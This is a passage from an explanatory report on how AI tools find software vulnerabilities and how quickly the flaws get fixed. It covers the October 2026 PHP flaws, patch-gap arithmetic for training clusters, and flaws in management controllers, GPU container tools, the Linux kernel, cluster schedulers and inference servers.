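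Anthropic also ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects and counted the crashes each one caused. Two earlier models each caused 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos caused 595. Several crashes can come from the same flaw, so these aren't counts of flaws. But every model was run on the same code, so a program in which one tool finds few flaws can still contain many that a better tool will find.

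Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Testing software can confirm these automatically, so false alarms are rare. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, all of them were real. Human experts reviewed 198 reports from Mythos and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. That figure measures how well the model rates severity, not how many of the reports were genuine. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and in April outsiders could check only a few of the findings.

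Confirming flaws is much harder when nobody filters the reports first. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a year in which fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw. He blamed much of this on AI-generated reports. He has also credited AI analysis tools with finding many genuine bugs, so his criticism is mainly of people who submit unchecked results.

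Finding flaws reduces their number only if someone fixes them. When Anthropic published its results in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched the same day, is meant to speed up the fixing by giving selected companies and open-source developers early access to the model. In the announcement, quoted on Willison's weblog, Anthropic said that partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own foundational systems. It also expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with worse intentions.

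### How many flaws one search leaves behind

If a search finds 66 new flaws, there were at least 66. To estimate how many remain, researchers need to know what share of flaws the search finds, which they can test by counting how many already known flaws it detects.

The security company Forescout ran such a test, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*. Forescout examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Code scanners used 32 rules to flag suspicious passages. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach the code, and the system tried to trigger each flaw by running the software. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312 candidates. These included 33 of the 82 known flaws that Forescout used for comparison, and the other 66 were new.

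The AI models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or at most $35 per new flaw. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and about 80 hours of validation. An earlier Forescout project took roughly nine months of manual code analysis, though it covered more stacks.

The following estimate is based on these counts, but Forescout did not make it. The system found 33 of 82 known flaws, or about 40%, and 66 flaws that nobody knew about. If it found the same share of the unknown flaws, there were about 164 of them (66 × 82/33), and it missed about 98.

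This is a version of the capture-recapture method that Geer describes. Biologists catch and mark some frogs, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the known flaws correspond to the marked frogs. With only 82 known flaws, sampling error alone means the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 51%, which would leave roughly 60 to 150 flaws.

The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is doubtful. Known flaws were probably easier to find than the rest. Forescout also based its scanning rules on records of earlier investigations, so the system may have been better at finding flaws like the known ones. Either problem would make 40% too high an estimate of the share of unknown flaws the system found, and the estimated number left rises quickly as that share falls.

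| Share of unknown flaws the system found | Unknown flaws before the search | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 129 | 63 |
| 40% | 164 | 98 |
| 20% | 330 | 264 |
| 10% | 660 | 594 |

The system was also worse at finding errors in a program's logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict. If it misses nearly all flaws of some kind, the 66 new finds are almost no help in estimating how many of those exist. The estimate of 98 could be too high if the 82 known flaws included an unusually large share of logic errors, because the system might then have found more than 40% of the remaining memory errors. But there are more reasons to think the estimate is too low.

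Repeated searches suggest the same. An earlier study had examined seven of the ten stacks, and researchers still found new flaws across the set. TechInformed reports that in a separate Forescout test, an AI model found a flaw in OpenNDS, software that runs login pages for public networks, which the company's own researchers had missed when they examined the code. The tests on OpenNDS cost less than 70 cents.

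Geer suggested having three or more independent teams test the same software and using the overlap between their results to estimate how many flaws they all missed. A laboratory could do this for its inference server, preferably with tools that work differently, since teams using the same AI model would tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the server look safer than it is.

### Writing code with fewer flaws to find

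Searching has to continue as long as developers keep adding flaws. Prevention reduces the number they add, and some methods remove whole classes of flaws without anyone finding each one.

#### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, the programmer must keep every read and write within the right piece of memory and avoid using memory after the program has released it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go enforce these rules automatically. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and the finished program stops if it tries to read or write past the end of a list.

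Since 2019, Google has written much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

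Android also provides some evidence that flaws can run out. Google did not rewrite most of the old code, yet reports of memory errors fell once developers added fewer new errors. If the old code had an endless supply of easily found flaws, reports should have stayed high. But Google also improved its defences and testing in those years, and AI tools had not yet searched the code as thoroughly as they can now.

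Rust would not have prevented the package server's flaw. The developer forgot a case in the permission check, and a program can grant permission to the wrong person without misusing any memory. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* found in a small, informal tally that memory errors accounted for fewer than half of OpenBSD's security bugs, so the benefit of Rust may vary a lot between programs.

Programs in memory-safe languages can still contain memory errors. Software that controls hardware must sometimes access memory directly, and Rust lets programmers mark sections of code where the compiler relaxes its checks. Mythos found a flaw in one such section of a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates customers sharing a cloud server. The flaw let software inside a virtual machine write to memory outside that machine, but Mythos could not turn this into a working exploit.

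Old code is the larger problem for AI laboratories. The Linux kernel is still mostly C, and the performance-critical parts of PyTorch are mostly C++. A laboratory can write its own new services in a memory-safe language, but they will run on millions of lines of code that others wrote in languages that are not memory-safe.

#### Removing unused code

A laboratory can remove code it doesn't need so that attackers can't exploit flaws in it. It can build its Linux kernel without drivers for hardware it doesn't own, and remove network services that no job uses. If its inference server accepts video, it can build FFmpeg with support for only the formats its customers need.

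Ozment and Schechter counted 140 reported flaws in 21.3 million lines of new or changed code, or 6.6 per million lines. If unused drivers have flaws at a similar rate, removing five million lines of them would eliminate roughly 33 flaws that people would eventually report, plus an unknown number that nobody would find. The real benefit could be smaller, because the kernel may never load many of those drivers and an attacker may have no way to reach them.

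This works for every kind of flaw, including logic errors, but only in code the laboratory can do without. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. A server that accepts video would probably need to keep that decoder. The package server's permission check is also essential.

#### Formal proof

A formal proof covers all of a program's inputs, whereas testing checks only some. Engineers write a mathematical description of what the program should do, then prove that the code always does it, using software to check each step of the proof.

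The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. At the same rate, 30 million lines of Linux would take around 38,000 person-years, and probably far more because the parts of a large kernel interact in many ways. AI tools that write proofs may reduce the work, but nobody is close to proving all of Linux correct.

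Proof is more practical for a small component that guards something valuable. The package server's permission rule is short: only a library's maintainers may replace it. Trying to prove that the code always enforces this rule would have failed at the forgotten case, alerting the developer to the mistake in March 2017, before any attacker could use it.

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. If the specification had omitted the same case, the proof would have succeeded and the server would still have been open to attack. The 2009 proof of seL4 also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly. And a proven permission check can't stop an intruder who steals a maintainer's password, because the server would be following its rule in accepting the replacement.

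## From public disclosure to an installed fix

When the maker of the package server released its fix on 1 April 2026, anyone could compare the new version with the old one and see that the permission check now covered an extra case. The fix protected laboratories that installed it, but attackers could use the same comparison to locate the flaw on servers still running the old version.

The comparison is easy for open-source software because developers make their changes in public. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, tells developers in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) to keep a fix out of every public branch until the release. Its example is a change whose title, "fix SQL injection in login handler", already discloses the flaw.

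With closed-source software, attackers must work out what a patch changed from the machine code, which takes more skill than reading source code. AI tools may be making this easier. Google's analysts think attackers may now find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for new zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

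Administrators have more to do in the same period. They must check that the fix doesn't break the programs that depend on it, find a time when the machines can stop, and install it on each one. For the package server, this period started on 1 April, two weeks before the maker announced what the fix was for.

### The exposure of one cluster

Three intervals determine how long a reported flaw endangers a particular system: the embargo, the time to first exploitation and the patch gap. Suppose a Linux kernel flaw lets a program in one container take over the whole machine. A laboratory runs Linux on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and restarts the machines only between training runs.

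| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers |
| 50 | The laboratory starts a 60-day training run |
| 60 | The maintainers release a fix and disclose the flaw |
| 64 | The first attacks begin somewhere in the world |
| 110 | The run ends, and administrators install the fix and restart the machines |

The embargo lasts 60 days and the patch gap is 50 days, for a total of 110 days. The time to first exploitation is four days, but these fall within the patch gap and don't add to the total.

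For the first 60 of those 110 days, only someone who found the flaw independently or received a leak can exploit it. For the next four days, attackers know about the flaw but are still building exploits. For the last 46, they have a working exploit and the laboratory has not installed a fix.

Much of the patch gap depends on when the fix happens to arrive. If the maintainers had finished on day 45, the laboratory could have installed the fix before the run began. If a disclosure falls at a random point in a 60-day run, the wait for the run to end averages 30 days. The laboratory can shorten this wait by pausing the run, installing the fix, and resuming from the last intermediate copy of the model. Linux can also take some kernel fixes without a restart, but a new accelerator driver generally requires stopping the jobs on that machine.

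### How often attackers exploit disclosed flaws

According to Google's figures, attackers ignore most flaws, so the wait matters less than it otherwise would. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

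| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | about 2.5 | about 7 |

N-days therefore account for about 60% of the growth, which supports Google's view that attackers are mainly getting faster at using published flaws. But zero-days are still the majority of exploited flaws in these counts. They jumped to 22 in August, and without that month their monthly average for 2026 would be a little over nine, not far above the 2025 level.

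*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The 2026 pace would break that record even without August. Of the 90, 43 affected business products, the highest share yet, and 21 of those 43 affected security or networking products. All these counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that they missed some on devices such as routers and firewalls, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders.

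The doubling of disclosures doesn't mean that software has twice as many flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, part of the long-term growth is because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE identifiers. But ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains that the official count also misses some of what AI tools find, because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier.

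One in 431 also understates the chance that attackers will eventually use a new flaw, because they had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in August before the count ended. Michael Daniel, who once oversaw the White House disclosure process, puts the historical exploitation rate at 5% or 6%. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers exploit about 2.7% of flaws rated critical and 0.9% of those rated high within 90 days of publication. Most flaws have lower ratings, so 61% of attacked flaws are rated below critical. A laboratory that rushes to install only critical fixes would leave most of the attacked flaws open.

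### How soon the first attack comes

Daniel told AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to publish a demonstration of an exploit, and another month or two for it to reach criminals' toolkits. He says the delay is now hours or days. This is an experienced observer's impression rather than a measured median, but several cases and other observers support it.

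BeyondTrust makes software that lets support staff control computers remotely. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in it that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of public disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The attackers gained higher privileges on victims' systems, stole data and installed further malware. Hacktron and BeyondTrust had followed the ordinary disclosure process, but a company that tested every update for two weeks before installing it would still have been exposed to all six groups.

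Charrier and colleagues describe a similar change among Chinese espionage groups. These groups once guarded their exploits closely, but more of them now attack the same flaw soon after its disclosure, which suggests that they develop exploits faster and share them.

Attackers also keep using old flaws, so an unpatched machine stays at risk after the news coverage ends. Zero Day Clock displays data from decoy systems, which in the first week of September 2026 still recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2019.

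### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. When it ran out of memory partway through a request, it could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it.

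On 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models. On 11 August, one of its researchers found that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI's researchers identified the flaw the same day.

The second team, at Google's security company Wiz, found a problem in PHP by accident. A researcher had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in the website program WordPress also affected a rival program, Drupal. Eight hours later the agent reported that Drupal was not affected, but that PHP itself had a problem. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays an article in TIME, places this in early August. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* dates the start of Wiz's investigation to 19 August and its report to the PHP team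 to 24 August. On Xataka's dates, the PHP team heard from both teams within two weeks.

The two companies then worked together to find the common cause and prepare a fix. About 15 people spoke almost daily for several weeks, although the companies were competitors and had no contract with each other. The work took two months because it required major changes to the PHP engine. The maintainers planned to release the fix at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, after an embargo of 72 days.

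The plan failed in the last few days. The table follows the Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Its information on the attacks comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the release |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | An attacker tries the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy systems | 4 days before |
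| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers spread on forums and social media | 23 hours before |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP team announces the coming fix and moves the release forward by a day | 18½ hours before |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its exploit working | 18 hours before |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Further attempts reach Amazon's decoys | 12 hours before |
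| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix | 6 hours before |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP team releases the fix | – |
| 21 October, 14:45 | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts | 45 minutes after |
| 21 October, 16:00 | Cloudflare has seen hundreds of thousands | 2 hours after |

The consultant who posted the identifiers on the forum Hacker News later apologised and wrote that a contact had told him there was no embargo. His post contained no technical details and exaggerated the severity. It still forced the PHP team to choose between releasing at once, which would have protected some users sooner, and giving Linux distributors time to prepare their packages. The team compromised by moving the release by one day.

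Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its images would be ready on time. The Foundation objected that attackers could study those images while nearly everyone else still had no fix. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several researchers first and had released the images to everyone, not just to customers. Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws by then, so waiting was also risky. But websites that didn't use Chainguard's images gained nothing from the early release and faced better-informed attackers for six more hours.

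French public administrations and the University of Vienna took their websites offline until they could install the fix. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, recommended isolating exposed systems that could not be patched immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

Amazon doesn't know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws, and the leak on 20 October came too late to explain it. The time to first exploitation was negative for these flaws, so Amazon advised administrators to search their logs from 17 October onwards, even if they had updated within minutes of the release.

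Most of the attempts seem to have failed. *What is PHP?* (Adam and Volz, 2026) reports that a risk analysis firm had found no confirmed break-ins as of 22 October. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* describes how the security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report. One likely reason the attempts failed is a standard defence that places a program's code and data at random positions in memory. A researcher told TechRadar that this made most of the published exploits unreliable (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck built an exploit that worked on several PHP versions despite the defence, so the defence mainly delayed attacks. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) later described a campaign that had reached 25 servers using the PHP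 flaws and a kernel flaw, but named no source.

Some websites that installed the fix on 21 October were still vulnerable. Two days later, the PHP team described another, less likely way to attack them and recommended a temporary change of settings until the next regular release.

### How many servers received the fix

Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations out of 119 million, and later counted about 29 million vulnerable ones. This looks like a fall of 37%, which Tom's Hardware estimates at roughly a million installations a day. If so, a patch gap of a few weeks would be normal for most of these servers.

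The data are limited because 62% of the servers don't reveal their PHP version. The other 38% come to about 45 million, almost exactly the same as the first count. Nearly every version in use was vulnerable before the release, so Censys had probably counted only the servers whose version it could read, and the true number was much higher. Many administrators also hid the version number after the disclosure, which would lower the count without fixing any servers. Some of the remaining 29 million may be safe, however, because Linux distributors often fix an old version without changing its number.

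Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* counts hosts, each of which can serve many websites, and estimates that between two million and more than five million are exposed. The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, which left over a third of PHP websites without an official fix, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. The Foundation and several distributors then published fixes for older versions, but administrators have to know about them and install them separately.

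PHP is also built into network equipment and storage devices. Palo Alto Networks, for example, issued an advisory for products that run its firewall software. An AI laboratory whose website doesn't use PHP may still have needed the fix, and would have had to wait for the equipment's maker to include it.

### Maintainers can't keep up with the reports

The PHP repair fixed only two flaws but occupied about 15 people for weeks. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, so it could hardly have handled ten such reports at once.

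Reports are arriving much faster than that. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme that uses AI to find bugs in open-source software and helps fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, along with 51 filed issues and 64 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers can accept or reject, so the 64 weren't yet fixes. OpenAI now regards patching bugs, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

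Counts of repaired flaws are hard to compare between finders. By April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos, whereas Microsoft's 59 Linux reports had led to 38 merged fixes. Microsoft's researchers sent a small number of findings to one well-staffed project, while Anthropic's figure covers thousands of findings across many projects, and many of those findings are probably still unchecked.

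A small shortfall in capacity soon creates a long wait. Suppose a project can check and fix 10 reports a month but receives 15. After a year, 60 are waiting, and a new report takes six months to reach the front of the queue. If the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 20% a year, it is about 11% over those six months, so someone else would find roughly six of the 60 waiting flaws. Handling the most serious reports first helps, but someone has to read every report to identify them.

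OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* aims to reduce the work each report creates for maintainers. OpenAI promises that security engineers will review each finding before it reaches the maintainers, and will help write the fix and its tests. The review filters out false alarms, but it can't replace the maintainers' judgement about code they will have to look after for years. The PHP maintainers, for instance, had spent two years debating how to repair the memory problem without breaking other people's extensions.

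Well-funded companies can have long embargoes too. A researcher reported a flaw in OpenAI's programming tool Codex on 2 June 2026, and the public advisory appeared 100 days later, on 10 September, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). OpenAI may have released the fix earlier.

### Updating faster without breaking the cluster

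Most businesses have tested updates at length because they tolerated almost no risk of breaking anything. Daniel thinks they no longer have time for that. He compares a 1% chance that a patch breaks something with an attack that could cost $50 million. His figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to the invented cluster.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour. Pausing the run for six hours to install a fix costs $120,000. A 1% chance that the update ruins a week of training, worth $3.36 million, adds an expected $33,600. If a break-in would cost $50 million, installing the fix is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

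A single routine flaw doesn't meet that test, since attackers only ever exploit a small share of new flaws, but one that they are already exploiting and could reach on this cluster easily does. Fixes also accumulate, and operators can install all of them in one pause. Pausing every two weeks would cut the average wait for a fix from 30 days to seven and cost about $600,000 over the run, so it would have to lower the chance of a break-in by 1.2 percentage points to break even. Both thresholds are lower for a laboratory whose model weights are worth far more than $50 million.

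Google wants organisations to choose what to patch based on what attackers are doing, rather than patching indiscriminately, and to automate repairs. Daniel advises small organisations to accept makers' updates as fast as they can. Google's advice also suits its business, since it sells threat intelligence, but selective patching makes sense for machines that are expensive to stop. Its weakness is that it relies on evidence from the first victims. In the BeyondTrust case, a team that waited for reports of attacks would have had a few days at most to respond.

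Both approaches can work in the same laboratory. Its package server, its public gateways and most of its inference servers can restart one at a time, so the laboratory can automatically update one machine first, then the rest an hour later if nothing breaks. An hour is long enough to notice an update that crashes at once, though probably not a malicious one. The training machines can be updated at the planned pauses, or at an unplanned one if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Restarting the package server would have interrupted downloads for a few minutes, which hardly justified leaving it without the fix from 1 April to 1 July.

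## Where AI infrastructure is exposed

A laboratory can restart its package server in a few minutes, but a firmware fix may take months to reach the laboratory, and a kernel fix can require stopping every job in the cluster. An intruder also gains more from some layers than from others. A flaw in an inference server may expose one model, while a flaw in the management controllers can expose every server in the building.

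### Management controllers

An intruder who takes over a server's management controller can do anything administrators use it for, including reinstalling the software and changing the firmware. Security software on the server is unlikely to detect this, because the controller runs separately from the operating system.

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach an affected controller over the network could take it over without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* warns that an attacker could then install malware, alter firmware, ruin components with excess voltage or make the server restart endlessly. The attacker might also send the same commands to every other controller on the management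 network. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on machines including HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight Nvidia accelerators.

The flaw's age is uncertain. Eclypsium had disclosed a very similar one in July 2023, and AMI's fix for it worked. But Eclypsium could not tell whether that fix or a change elsewhere in the firmware had introduced the new flaw. If the fix introduced it, the new flaw lasted about 20 months.

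AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025, but only to server makers. Each maker had to build it into its own firmware update, and customers then had to take their servers out of service to install it. HPE and Lenovo had already passed the patch on by the time The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw that month. In late June, some companies were still waiting for complete patches, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a repost of a Network World article.

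On 25 June 2025, 106 days after AMI fixed a flaw in its management-controller software, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* (2025) notes that it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue.

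Eclypsium found about 1,000 controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. Taking a controller off the internet keeps strangers from reaching it, but not an intruder already on the management network. New servers need checking too, because they usually arrive with old firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium also showed that malicious controller firmware could remain on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next.

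### Container tools for accelerators

A container normally has no access to the machine's GPUs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides that access by connecting each new container to the GPUs and their driver. Part of the toolkit runs outside the container with the machine's highest privileges, so a mistake in that part can let a program in a container take over the whole machine.

Wiz found such a mistake and reported it to Nvidia on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7, although it affected the older ones only in one mode of operation. This range doesn't show when the mistake entered the code, so its age is unclear.

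The danger is greatest at cloud companies that run several customers' containers on the same machine. One customer could have used the flaw to read or alter the others' data and models. A few months earlier, Wiz had shown that similar container flaws exposed customers' data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

A laboratory that runs only its own containers faces less risk from other customers, but it still has to trust everything inside those containers. Even a machine with no internet connection can be at risk. In the package server example, the outside group could have replaced a library that engineers then built into a container.

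This flaw was easier to fix than the one in MegaRAC. Administrators could install a new version of the toolkit, or turn off the optional feature that contained the flaw until they could update. But Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, which could also let an attacker take over the whole machine. Wiz concludes that containers alone are too weak a barrier between customers.

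Nobody seems to have exploited the 2025 flaw before its disclosure. CISA's assessment of 18 July 2025, in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, rates the technical impact as "total" and lists known exploitation as "none".

### The operating system

The Linux kernel controls which programs may use which memory, files and devices. An intruder who takes over the kernel can read the data of every job on the machine, including any credentials those jobs use.

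In 2017 a developer sped up some of the Linux kernel's encryption code and accidentally gave ordinary users a way to take full control. The flaw, later named Copy Fail, stayed in the code for more than eight years, compared with an average of 4.7 years for Linux flaws in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with the help of an AI code-analysis tool (Infosecurity Magazine, *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, 2026). The fix removes the 2017 speedup.

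Lee reported the flaw on 23 March 2026. The maintainers added the fix to the kernel's public code on 1 April, but the flaw was not disclosed until 29 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). During those four weeks, anyone who read the kernel's changes closely could have worked out the flaw before most administrators had heard of it. A working exploit was public within a day of the disclosure. CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May, according to VPNCentral's *CISA warns Linux Copy Fail flaw is being exploited to gain root access* (2026).

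An attacker can exploit Copy Fail by running code as an ordinary user, according to VPNCentral and notices from universities. Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the attacker needs physical access to the machine appears to be wrong. On a laptop with one owner, such a flaw adds little to what an intruder can already do. But a shared cluster may have hundreds of users, whose jobs all run libraries written by strangers. One malicious library in one job could let an attacker take over a machine and every container on it. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) therefore told administrators to start with shared machines and those that run containers.

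Because the faulty code was in the kernel, installing the fix generally meant restarting the machine. Penn State restarted its cluster on 30 April, the day it found that the cluster was vulnerable, and lost every running job (Penn State ICDS, *Security Advisory 2026-04-30*, 2026). EPFL in Switzerland temporarily restricted access but let running jobs continue while its staff studied the problem (EPFL SCITAS, *Security Update*, 2026). That kept new attackers out, but a job already running could have contained an exploit.

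Norway's national supercomputing service restricted access at 11:30 on 30 April and had three supercomputers patched and back in production by 19:42. But the whole incident, which also affected storage and other services, lasted just over three days (Sigma2, *Security incident, copy.fail*, 2026).

### Cluster schedulers

Ray is an open-source program that divides work such as training a model among many machines. Its users include OpenAI, Uber and Netflix, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*. Ray accepts jobs over the network and originally did not check who sent them. A job is a program, so anyone who could connect to Ray could run any program on those machines.

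The security firm Bishop Fox discovered the problem with Ray's open interface in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputes that it is a vulnerability. When researchers published five reports about Ray, Anyscale fixed four of the problems but left the interface open. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called the reported problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The security company Oligo later reported that attackers were using the open interface widely and could steal sensitive data or take over computing power, according to TechTarget.

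NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* lists the reported vulnerability in Ray as disputed. According to the entry, Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because Ray's documentation says the software should be used only on a strictly controlled network.

Anyscale has a point, because a scheduler is meant to run whatever its users send, and the open interface does no harm if only those users can reach it. But the cluster has no other defence if an intruder gets into even one minor machine on the controlled network, since Ray will accept jobs from there too. CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability includes a server that ships with a default password, and a server with no password is hard to distinguish from that.

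The label also affects what administrators do. Those who consider the interface a flaw will look for an update, and until recently there wasn't one. Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a secret token from anyone who submits a job, but the operator has to turn this on, so updating alone doesn't protect the interface. Administrators who see the problem as misuse will check which machines can reach Ray, which was the right response even before the update.

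Fixing ordinary flaws in schedulers can also be disruptive. On 24 August 2026, the University of California, Davis told users of its clusters that researchers had reported several undisclosed flaws in the Slurm scheduler and that the developer would release a fix on 2 September. The university blocked any new job that would still be running on that date and warned that it might cancel older ones. UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) describes the flaws only as reportedly letting people gain higher privileges. For nine days, the university could prepare for the update but knew too little about the flaws to look for attacks.

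Changing secret keys after a vulnerability is found can be more disruptive than updating the software. Slurm clusters commonly use a service called MUNGE to check who is sending a request, using a secret key that the machines share. After a flaw in MUNGE became public in February 2026, administrators in slurm-users' *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) reported that updating caused no trouble, but one had put off changing the keys until the next scheduled maintenance because changing them would interrupt work. If an intruder had already copied a key, it would have stayed valid until then.

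### Inference servers

An intruder who can run code on an inference server could copy the model's weights and everything customers send, and could use any credentials on the machine to reach other systems.

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack read network messages with a Python feature that is unsafe for untrusted data. Llama Stack did not check who had sent the messages, so an outsider could have made it run their own code. Oligo then found nearly the same mistake in five other projects.

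| Project | Developer | State of the fix in Oligo's report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | New, safe engine became the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None |

Developers had copied some of this code from one project to another. The faulty file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular reused code from both. Fixing one project's copy does not fix the others. Meta's public fix in October 2024 gave attackers a hint about what to look for elsewhere, seven months before the fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. A laboratory that ran two different inference servers, hoping that one flaw would not affect both, might have had the same flaw in each.

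Most of these fixes need only a software update, but vLLM's older engine remains vulnerable for anyone who still selects it, according to DigiconAsia. The flaw can't have been in vLLM for much more than two years, because the project dates from 2023. Oligo found thousands of connections of the affected type open to the internet, some clearly belonging to servers in use, but did not show that all of those servers had the flaw.

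### Google's count of flaws in AI software

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's summary of the group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). More than 1,500 of them became public in the first eight months of 2026. That is at least 188 a month, up from at most 48 a month in 2025. Disclosures across all software only about doubled.

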